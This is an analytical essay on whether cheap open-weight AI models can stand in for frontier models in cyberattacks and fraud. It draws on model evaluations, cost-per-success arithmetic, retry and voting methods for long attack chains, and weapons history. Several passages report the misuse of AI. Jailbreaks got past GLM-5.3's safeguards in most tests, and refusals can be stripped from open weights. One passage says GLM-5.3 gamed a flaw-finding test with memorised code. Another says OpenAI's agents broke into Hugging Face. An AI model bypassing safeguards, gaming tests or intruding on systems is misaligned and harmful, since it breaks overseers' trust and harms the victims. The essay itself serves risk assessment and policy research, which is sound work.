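# Can cheap open-weight AI models replace frontier models for misuse?

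## What it means for a cheap model to replace a frontier one

Large language models are programs that write text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A handful of companies make the most capable ones, called frontier models, and most of those companies sell online access without releasing the model itself. Other developers, including several strong Chinese ones, publish models that anyone can download. These models usually trail the private ones by some months and cost much less to use. Lawful customers have already begun to switch. The European online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American services to Chinese downloadable models and says its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network or run a fraud can make the same switch.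 How much they would lose by switching is disputed, and the dispute grew sharper in 2026.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also warned that the ability would soon spread, and less than six months later its own researchers reported that it had. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released for download in August. They found it close to Mythos Preview at building working attacks,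 with 50 successes in 410 attempts on one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Z.ai had announced a two-week delay to the download because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

By September, at least on some tests, the free model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April. Sceptics doubted early on that Mythos Preview was so exceptional, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* suggests that Anthropic may have a commercial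 motive for raising the alarm, since cheap downloadable models take business from companies like it, but admits this is speculation. The frontier has also moved since April, so GLM-5.3 was approaching a level that the best models had already passed. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attack scenarios, while leading private models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate rounds, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

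### Weights, tokens, agents and safeguards

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts well. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them, according to the GLM-5 Team's model page *GLM-5.3* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone can run, alter and share it, and nobody can recall it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can monitor use, refuse requests or cut off access.

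Developers count and price the use of a model in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Mythos Preview costs its approved users $25 for every million tokens it reads and $125 for every million it writes. For GLM-5.3 Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A million tokens is less than it sounds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, allows up to 100 million for one simulated attack on a network in the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

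Jobs of that length are done by an agent, a model that acts in a loop. It chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, splits up the work and checks the results. A good harness can make a mediocre model much more useful, and it doesn't have to come from the model's developer. Z.ai ran several of its own tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic. Many of those tests involve vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and exploits, which are working code that uses those flaws.

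Safeguards are the measures developers use against misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is part of the weights. They also filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but these safeguards are part of the service, so they don't come with published weights. AISI adds that people who have the weights can often undo the trained refusals easily too.

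### Cheap, small and open

Low price, small size and openness are separate properties that matter to an attacker for different reasons, though the common phrase "cheap open model" lumps them together.

Closed models can also be cheap. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek V3.1, then the best model from the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. The result rests on a single pair of models, and the Commerce Secretary announced it as proof of American dominance, so it is poor evidence that closed models are cheaper in general. But CAISI was right to compare the total cost of finishing a task. That cost depends on the number of tokens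 used as well as the price of each, so a model with a low list price can still be expensive to use. An attacker who chose GPT-5-mini would save money, but OpenAI could still monitor their use.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter relative of GLM-5.3, is open and very cheap per token, but it is a large model. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. IntuitionLabs reports that the model has about 320 billion weights but uses only 18 billion at any moment. This keeps the price down because the computer does little arithmetic for each token, but its memory still has to hold all the weights. APXML's hardware guide *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips as the requirement for running the model uncompressed. A model that fits on a good laptop has a few billion weights, perhaps a fiftieth as many.

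Most attackers who wanted to run such a model themselves would have to rent the machines. Tom's Hardware calculated that eight rented H200s would cost about $30 an hour, and that writing 100 million tokens at 100 tokens a second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Z.ai's own service would charge at most $440 for the same amount of text from GLM-5.3. Much of the difference probably arises because the calculation assumes the rented machines serve one request at a time, while operators normally run many together. The article also gives GLM-5.3's size as 306 gigabytes, a figure that fits Flash instead; 753 billion weights at one byte each take about 753 gigabytes. Price comparisons tend to omit that the low advertised price is for a service whose operator can see what passes through it. Attackers who want to hide their use from everyone need a private copy, and have to pay to run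 it.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model, no company can refuse the request, notice a pattern of misuse or withdraw the model after a scandal. Hugging Face, the site where developers post model files, counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and users had already posted 37 compressed versions. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for any model with dangerous abilities. It also lists benefits of openness, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and safety research that needs the weights. Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to a software executive cited by Cybernews.

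### Three senses of "replace"

Substitution means using a cheaper or weaker tool to reach the same harmful result as a scarce, stronger one. People who disagree about whether this is possible often use different standards for what counts as the same result.

Under the strictest standard, a cheap model replaces a frontier one only if it does the same task equally well. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both solved some of AISI's hacking exercises on every attempt. On those exercises, the average cost was $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, so there was no benefit to paying more for Opus. But this comparison includes only exercises that the cheaper model can solve, so it doesn't cover the ones that only the stronger model can solve.

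A looser standard lets the attacker make up for a weaker model with more attempts or more human work. Suppose a strong model succeeds once in four tries and a cheap one once in twenty. Running the cheap one five times as often roughly closes the gap, as long as the attacker can recognise a success and failures don't alert the victim. If the cheap model has no chance of succeeding, only human work can help, and the amount needed depends on why the model fails. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from too little hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. An attacker of modest ability could perhaps fix the planning problem by keeping track of the plan for the model, but making up for missing hacking skill would take an expert.

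Some attackers have no use for most of a frontier model's extra ability. A fraudster who writes to a hundred thousand people needs only a few to reply, and an extortionist who does not care which company pays can look for one that never installed last year's security patches. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI-generated material for scams, fraud and blackmail as already well documented. A spy service that wants to break into one particular ministry with a good security team cannot switch to an easier target. So the same cheap model may fully replace a frontier model for one attacker and be useless to another, and the freedom to choose victims probably explains more of that difference than the type of crime does.

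Timing complicates all of this. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it, and for hacking AISI puts it at four to seven months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, arrives at the upper end of that range. Defenders can use the interval. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, and every flaw that somebody then repairs is one fewer for GLM-5.3 to exploit. A benchmark keeps its flaws for ever, so two models with equal scores may be worth quite different amounts to an attacker if one of them arrived half a year later. (Finding a flaw is of course only part of the work, and owners can be slow to install repairs.)

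### What the attacker could use instead

A cheap model can be compared with the tools attackers already have, as well as with a frontier model. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with those tools. An open-weight model far below the frontier can still add a lot of risk if attackers previously had nothing like it, and one that equals the frontier can add little if they already had other good means.

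Web search is the most basic of those means. It is free and turns up a lot of published technical material, but the searcher has to know what to look for, judge which pages are right and adapt them to the case at hand. The next is software that scans for and exploits known weaknesses, which security professionals and criminals were sharing long before language models could program. It is often enough for attacks on neglected systems but works less well on flaws that nobody has described. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

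Attackers who can hire an expert can fill that gap. Anthropic argued for restricting its model partly because so few people had the necessary expertise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step network attack. A full-length run of GLM-5.2 costs roughly $46 but completes only part of the attack. An attacker must also find, pay and trust the expert, who could go to the police.

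The remaining option is a closed model with its safeguards in place, and the evidence on how well those safeguards work is mixed. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of those techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the techniques. Bengio and colleagues note that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. Companies see best what happens on their own services, so much of that use presumably got past some safeguards. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has also offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks, which gives attackers a reason to pose as those professionals or steal their passwords.

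OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even the retrained model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. Every published model adds to the tools attackers already have, which raises the baseline for the next release. This is one reason people disagree about how much marginal risk should count in decisions to publish.

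### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence settles whether a cheap model can replace a frontier one. Theory can work out how many weak attempts equal a strong one once somebody supplies the success rates, but it cannot supply them. The history of weapons gives real cases of costly arms reaching poorer users, and of what held them up, though nobody can copy a missile for free as they can a file. Measurements of lag and price date the moment when an open-weight model matches a closed one on a test, and leave open whether anyone exploits the match. Laboratory tests establish what a model can do under set conditions, and the conditions mislead in both directions: AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, which flatters the model, while AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance (testers call this elicitation), which does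 the opposite. Memory can pass for skill, too. Irregular's review of GLM-5.3's successful runs at finding flaws showed that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a tool than with the means they had before, but the volunteers are not criminals and the tasks are stand-ins. Records of misuse concern real attackers, mostly the ones whom somebody noticed, and a person who runs a private copy is the hardest to notice; Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common AI-assisted crime is remain limited. Expert judgement reaches questions on which nobody has data, and it can shift quickly. At the end of October 2026, after a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, Nathan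 Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, took up the doubt in his own title, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

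## Theory: when many cheap attempts equal one strong attempt

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries, 64% in twenty and 95% in fifty-nine. With fourteen tries, it has slightly better odds than a model that succeeds half the time and tries once.

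Whether fourteen tries are a bargain depends on the cost of each try. A success takes 1/p tries on average, so if each try costs c, each success costs c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used this ratio to compare language models, treating the cost as infinite for a model that never succeeds. It scored the models on questions with known answers, so checking whether a try had worked added nothing to the cost. An attacker has no known answers to check against. If checking each try and risking alerting the victim add v to its cost, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p.

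Suppose a frontier model costs $100 per run and succeeds half the time, while a cheap model costs $2 per run and succeeds 5% of the time.

| | Cost of a run | Success rate | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $50 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $100 | 50% | $200 | $300 |
| Cheap model | $2 | 5% | $40 | $1,040 |

The ranking flips because the cheap model needs twenty checks for every success and the frontier model needs two. They break even when a check costs about $9, or roughly eleven minutes of work at $50 an hour. Token prices matter less once checking costs money. When v is $50, cutting the price of a cheap run from $2 to 20 cents lowers the cost per success only from $1,040 to $1,004, while doubling the cheap model's success rate would halve it.

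The size of v varies greatly between kinds of harm. For software exploits, v is close to zero because a computer can test automatically whether an exploit works. Someone following a model's laboratory advice finds out whether it was right only after buying materials and doing the work. An intruder on a live network may get only one try before the defenders notice.

### When more tries stop helping

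Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argued that hacking has become a contest of spending. Proof of work is the scheme by which some digital currencies reward whoever does the most computation. He drew on AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, in which models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Breunig priced an attempt at $12,500, which would put each success at about $42,000. (He charged every token at the price for writing. Reading costs a fifth as much, so the real bill was probably lower.)

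The programmer antirez thinks the proof-of-work analogy is wrong. Enough computation will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model can explore only so many paths through a program, and after that its intelligence is the limit. His example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that a reader can spot only by seeing how several faults combine. He claims that a weak model could run forever without making the connection. It may report a flaw in the right place, but only by matching patterns, without understanding why the flaw matters. If he is right, p is zero for that flaw, and no number of cheap attempts will find it. The false alarms also raise v, because somebody has to sort through them. His evidence is his own informal trials, and he doesn't say how many runs he did.

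Repetition can also fail when p is above zero on average. Imagine two models that each score 5% on a test of a hundred tasks. One has a 5% chance at every task, so with fifty-nine tries at each it would solve about ninety-five of them. The other solves the same five tasks every time and never solves the rest, so further tries add nothing. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested small open models on 128 maths problems and showed that real models lie somewhere between these two. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny success rates. Brown and colleagues had found this slow improvement in 2024 but had no explanation for it.

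*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports a similar result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Over 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Switching models did not help much either, because different models mostly solved the same problems. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch AI attributes this to its being the only one that could search the web. An attacker whose cheap model is stuck may therefore gain more from a better harness, such as one with web search, than from more runs.

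Stronger models have since solved more of this benchmark, and they also benefit from repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the hardest problems at least once, including one that no earlier model had solved. An attacker with access to a frontier model can also pay for more attempts, so a cheap model has to match what the frontier model achieves over repeated attempts.

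### What a run of failures proves

A cheap model that fails every time may still have a success rate p above zero. The probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% only once p exceeds about 3/N. So N straight failures show, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 3/N. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from zero cases that a drug is harmless.

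Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs and tried each 100 more times without success. For any one problem, 132 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, the $2-per-attempt model in the invented example would cost about $88 per success, less than half the frontier model's $200. If checking is free, it would take around 300 straight failures to show that the cheap model costs more per success.

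Safety tests often involve far fewer runs. In the AISI test that Breunig discusses, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never completed the network attack in ten attempts each. The exact version of the calculation, which is better for such small numbers, allows each of them a true success rate of up to 26%, close to Mythos Preview's observed 30%. (How far each run got is better evidence of a gap than this count.)

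Epoch AI gives a reason to take small success rates seriously. A model with a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step problem will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand tries, and would need 709 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. A test with 100 tries would probably miss an ability that someone with a few thousand dollars and an automatic way to check answers could exploit.

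### How close repetition has brought small models to large ones

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition maths problems. The small model wrote many partial solutions, and a second model, trained to judge reasoning step by step, chose which to continue. The large model had no such help and made one attempt at each problem. The judging models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, so the combined system was not always small.

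The results depended heavily on the choice of judge, and with some judges the search did worse than a plain majority vote among the answers. On a harder contest, more tries made it much more likely that at least one answer was correct, but the final answers improved only moderately because the judges often failed to pick out the correct one. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same problem in finding the right place to click on a screen. Eight tries raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points if a perfect judge chose among them, but often only one or two of the eight were right, so methods that look for agreement missed them.

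This matters for misuse because some attackers can tell for certain, without extra effort, whether an attempt succeeded. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, so results from maths contests probably understate how much repeated attempts help there. Those results probably overstate the benefit for tasks where a good answer is hard to tell from a merely plausible one.

The gains from extra attempts also shrink, and they can stop. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, given enough parallel tries, often matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model with no extra tries, but then stopped improving. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems of adjustable length. Repetition helped most on the short problems, and each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tries.

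Erol and colleagues found that asking a model three or four times and taking the majority answer saved no money on any of their six tests. Low-priced models were far more economical on simple tasks. On two-digit addition, the small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer, against nearly two cents for OpenAI's o1. But on problems from a hard maths contest, with a human expert available as a fallback, Llama cost $15.33 per problem and OpenAI's o3-mini cost $2.03. Being open-weight did not determine which model cost less, since the cheapest option on another maths test was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the prices are out of date, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formula.

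*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that developers who expect users to run a model many times should train a smaller model for longer on the same training budget. If open-weight developers follow that advice, the small models available to attackers will be better suited to repeated attempts than today's are.

### Long chains of steps

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attack. If each step succeeds with probability r, an attack of s steps succeeds with probability r^s. Over the 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack, 99% reliability per step gives about 72% completion, and 95% gives about 19%. At 80%, the attack would succeed less than once in a thousand runs. Two models with almost equal reliability on single steps can therefore have very different chances of completing the whole attack.

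A low price can partly make up for this. If a full run cost $100 with the 99% model and $2 with the 95% model, a completed chain would cost about $138 with the first and $10 with the second. At 80% per step, the $2 model would cost about $2,500 per completed chain. These estimates assume that failed runs have no other consequences, but more than a thousand failed intrusions on a real network would almost certainly be noticed.

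Real agents tend to do worse than r^s. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), reliability falls faster with task length than the formula predicts because errors are correlated from step to step. Correlation alone would not cause this, since when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs are error-free. A rising error rate would cause it, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Larger open models were more reliable per step, though the relationship was loose, and the closed models in the study were not far ahead of the best open ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such studies, finds that the first mistake usually comes many steps before anything visibly goes wrong, so an attacker who waits for a visible problem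 before going back may not go back far enough.

Retrying individual steps can make a long chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose the harness detects every failed step and allows one retry. A step with 95% reliability then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the 32-step chain succeeds 92% of the time, with about 5% more steps. The weaker model with retries now completes the chain more often than the 99% model without them. If the harness detects only half of the failures, completion drops to about 43%, so easy checking matters as much within a chain as it does between runs. Some steps also can't be retried, such as one that sets off an alarm.

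When there is no way to check an answer, voting can sometimes take the place of a check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves to shift twenty disks between three pegs. Fresh copies of a small model voted on each move until one answer led by three votes. Each copy saw only the rules, a strategy and the current position, and the system threw out any reply that was too long or badly formatted. It finished without an error. By their formula, a lead of k votes turns a step reliability of p into 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), so a lead of three turns 95% into 99.985%. A 32-step chain would then succeed more than 99% of the time, for a little over three times as many calls. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

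Meyerson and colleagues advise choosing the model with the lowest c/p, the ratio of cost to success rate. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest ratio, but they ran the full puzzle on a small closed model from OpenAI because its service was more dependable.

But voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so a p above zero is not enough. The puzzle made that easy because the instructions included the strategy and every move was about equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on another puzzle, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were trivial, but on a few the models made the same mistake more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with eleven pieces a side and 16% with twelve. Letting the model look several moves ahead when votes disagreed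 raised these figures to 100% and 56%. The hard moves differed between models, so a mixture of models might solve more of them, although Epoch AI's runs suggest that when different models attempt whole problems, they mostly fail on the same ones.

A network attack probably resembles the second puzzle more. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 in the AISI test, apparently at a hard step that retries would not get past. Steps that need a new idea are even harder to split up. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (Naskręcki) describes eleven attempts at a problem with seven steps, each needing its own insight. One attempt was correct, about the rate expected if each step had a 70% chance of success, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. Someone able to recognise the good parts could have assembled much of it, though an attacker with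 that skill needs the model less.

### One big prize or many small ones

Economists distinguish several ways that separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) considers goods that a whole community shares, such as defence in a disaster. Sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as in a chain, and sometimes only the best one does, as when anybody's effort might win a single overwhelming prize. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to computer systems, along with the ordinary one in which total effort counts, and illustrates them with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' combined work or on the height of its lowest point, and if there are several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

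Mass fraud is close to the total-effort case. Each victim adds to the fraudster's income, and a fraudster whose messages work half as well can make up for it by sending twice as many, until the supply of potential victims runs out. With a fixed list of 50,000 addresses, a model whose messages draw one reply per thousand gets 50 replies and one whose messages draw two gets 100. Sending more messages to the same people will not close that gap. Answering the replies also used to take human time, which is v in this case.

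Finding a new exploit is a best-shot problem, because the attacker needs only one that works and can then copy it for free, while near misses are worth nothing. Many attempts by a cheap model can still succeed if p is high enough and checking is cheap, but they do badly when the task demands quality far above the model's usual level. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Making a thousand times as many attempts therefore adds fewer than two standard deviations, and the average attempt from a model whose mean is five standard deviations higher is better than the expected best of the million.

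The weakest-link case applies to many defenders as well as to the attacker's own chain of steps. Varian shows that as more people join a system, it becomes less reliable if security depends on the least careful person, and more reliable if it depends on everyone's total effort. An attacker who will accept any way into a large organisation is looking for its weakest point, so a mediocre model that cheaply checks every possible entry point may do as well as an excellent one.

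Varian also models an attacker and a defender whose efforts offset each other. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does enough to keep them away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort. A cheaper model reduces the attacker's cost of effort, so it could move a target from the first case to the second without adding any new ability. This holds only where each additional unit of effort brings the attacker more success, which isn't true of finding subtle flaws if antirez is right.

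Defenders can buy the same cheap tokens. Breunig expects companies that rely on the same open-source software to jointly pay to search it for flaws, which would protect it better than any one of them could afford to. He also notes that a flaw in widely used software is worth more to attackers, so they will spend more to find one.

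## History: how physical weapons and software weapons spread

Running a cheap model ten times brings ten times the expected successes of running it once. In battle, a force's strength can grow faster than its size. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much faster during the First World War, and M. Osipov independently reached the same result in Russia.

Lanchester's square law describes two forces shooting at each other from a distance. Suppose Red has R units and Blue has B, and each Red unit disables r Blue units an hour while each Blue unit disables b Red units. Red then loses bB units an hour and Blue loses rR, so rR² − bB² stays constant. The side with the larger product of quality (r or b) and squared numbers therefore still has units left when the other has none. For example, 300 cheap units would fight 100 units of nine times the quality to a draw, and 400 would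 win with about 265 left.

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. This works only if every unit is in range at once, aims at a particular enemy and moves on to another when that one is out of action. If the 300 cheap units arrive in three groups of 100, the better force destroys each group in turn and has about 82 units left. The law also fails when soldiers fight one against one, as with spears, or fire blindly into an area, because strength then grows only in proportion to numbers. Under those conditions, it would take 900 cheap units to match the 100 good ones. Real battles mix these conditions, so some analysts raise numbers to the power of 1.5. By that measure, having three times as many units makes up for the enemy's units being about five times better.

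Repeated attempts with a cheap model resemble the proportional case at best. A hundred attempts to find a flaw in a program don't protect one another, and a failed attempt doesn't weaken the program. The square law would therefore overstate what many attempts can do, except perhaps when an attacker starts so many intrusions at once that a security team can't investigate them all.

### Cheap drones against costly missiles

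One-way attack drones, which fly into their target and explode, don't fit the square law well either, since they don't shoot at the defences. The salvo model, which Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published in 1995 for missile battles between ships, fits them better. It subtracts the missiles that the defenders can intercept from the number that arrive together, and only the remainder does damage. Suppose a city's defences can stop 80 drones in a night. Then 20 drones get through in an attack of 100, and 120 get through in an attack of 200, so doubling the attack multiplies the damage by six.

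Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, use the term "precise mass" for weapons that are cheap, numerous and accurate. They argue that accurate long-range strikes were close to an American monopoly for decades because a country needed the weapons, satellites and aircraft to find targets, and a lot of money and well-trained people to make the system work. Better manufacturing, commercial satellites and wider knowledge of guidance then removed much of that barrier. Ukraine, whose economy ranks 57th in the world, can produce four million drones a year. Russia has fired thousands of Iran's Shahed drones at Ukraine, and the Houthi movement in Yemen uses them against ships.

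Horowitz and Schwartz give only rough prices. A one-way attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars or less, while an American standoff missile, which an aircraft launches from a safe distance, costs up to $2 million. They judge that Shahed drone attacks are affordable even if only 10% or 20% succeed. At an assumed $50,000 per drone, each success would cost $250,000 to $500,000, so even a $2 million missile that never failed would cost at least four times as much. But the drone carries a much smaller warhead, and drones cannot destroy a deep bunker in any number. Horowitz was a Pentagon official for emerging capabilities until 2024, and the essay urges the Pentagon to spend more on cheap weapons.

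Ukraine's own counts suggest that more drones get past its defences than Horowitz and Schwartz thought Russia needed. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026 and Ukraine stopped 4,859 of them, or 75%, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Ukraine stopped 89% of the conventional drones but only 66% of a faster, jet-powered type. In one week in late November, it stopped 77.4% of the jets and 91% of all other drones, including decoys, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and about 70 other drones that week, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

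All these numbers come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to report success, and outsiders can't easily check them. A drone that evades the defences may still miss its target, so the share that does damage is lower than the share that gets through.

Russia responded to good defences by buying better drones as well as more of them. A jet drone was about three times as likely as a conventional one to get through in October, and about two and a half times as likely as the other drones in a week of late November. Jets are therefore the better buy if they do the same damage and cost less than two and a half to three times as much. Russia evidently thinks they are worth the price, since they made up nearly 60% of its launches that week. Ukrainian aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse claims in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) that Russia planned to build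 at least 3,000 jets a month by the end of the year. Russia was already launching them faster than that in November, so either the plan is out of date or Russia was using up stocks.

Ukraine stopped a larger share of jet drones as the attacks grew, although the salvo model predicts a smaller one. The October figures imply roughly 125 jet launches a day, of which Ukraine stopped 66%. In the November week there were 161 a day, and it stopped 77%. The defences had improved, probably through practice and new equipment, but not steadily. The Ukrainian air force had already reported a record 84% on 30 September, apparently from a single daytime raid, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

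The defender's cost depends on how it stops the drones. Horowitz and Schwartz warn that using million-dollar missiles against cheap drones is a losing proposition over time. At one such missile per drone, stopping nearly 1,600 drones in the November week would have cost Ukraine about $1.6 billion. But Ukraine also uses electronic jamming, mobile fire groups and drone crews, which presumably cost far less per drone stopped.

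Defences have made cheap weapons obsolete before. *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014) is a debate between Jon Lindsay and Kello over whether computer attacks had changed international conflict. Lindsay, the sceptic, used the torpedo boat as an example. French naval thinkers of the nineteenth century expected these small, cheap boats to make battleships obsolete. The British added searchlights, quick-firing small guns and thicker armour to their ships, and the torpedo boat became obsolete instead. Lindsay wasn't writing about drones, and a defence that worked against boats in the 1900s doesn't prove anything about the 2020s. But his example shows why a favourable cost ratio at one moment is weak evidence about the next decade.

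Horowitz and Schwartz expect drones to overwhelm or use up defences while stealthy aircraft and submarines destroy the most important targets. They don't claim that cheap weapons replace expensive ones in general. An attacker could similarly use a cheap model to search widely and pay for a frontier model only at the hard step.

### A leaked exploit and a tailored one

EternalBlue was a Microsoft Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built around a flaw it kept from Microsoft for several years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The month before, Microsoft had released a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, but many computer owners hadn't installed it.

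On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding $300 to $600 to unlock them. It infected more than 300,000 computers in four days, and estimates of the losses run up to $4 billion. The suspected attackers were the Lazarus Group, hackers with links to North Korea. In late June somebody reused EternalBlue in another program, NotPetya, which disrupted Ukrainian ministries, banks and metro systems and infected computers in a dozen other countries. According to the CIA and the Ukrainian authorities, Russia was probably responsible.

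The people who built WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to find the flaw or write the exploit, because one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies had done that work and a leak had made it freely available. They still had to build the rest of each program, which took some skill.

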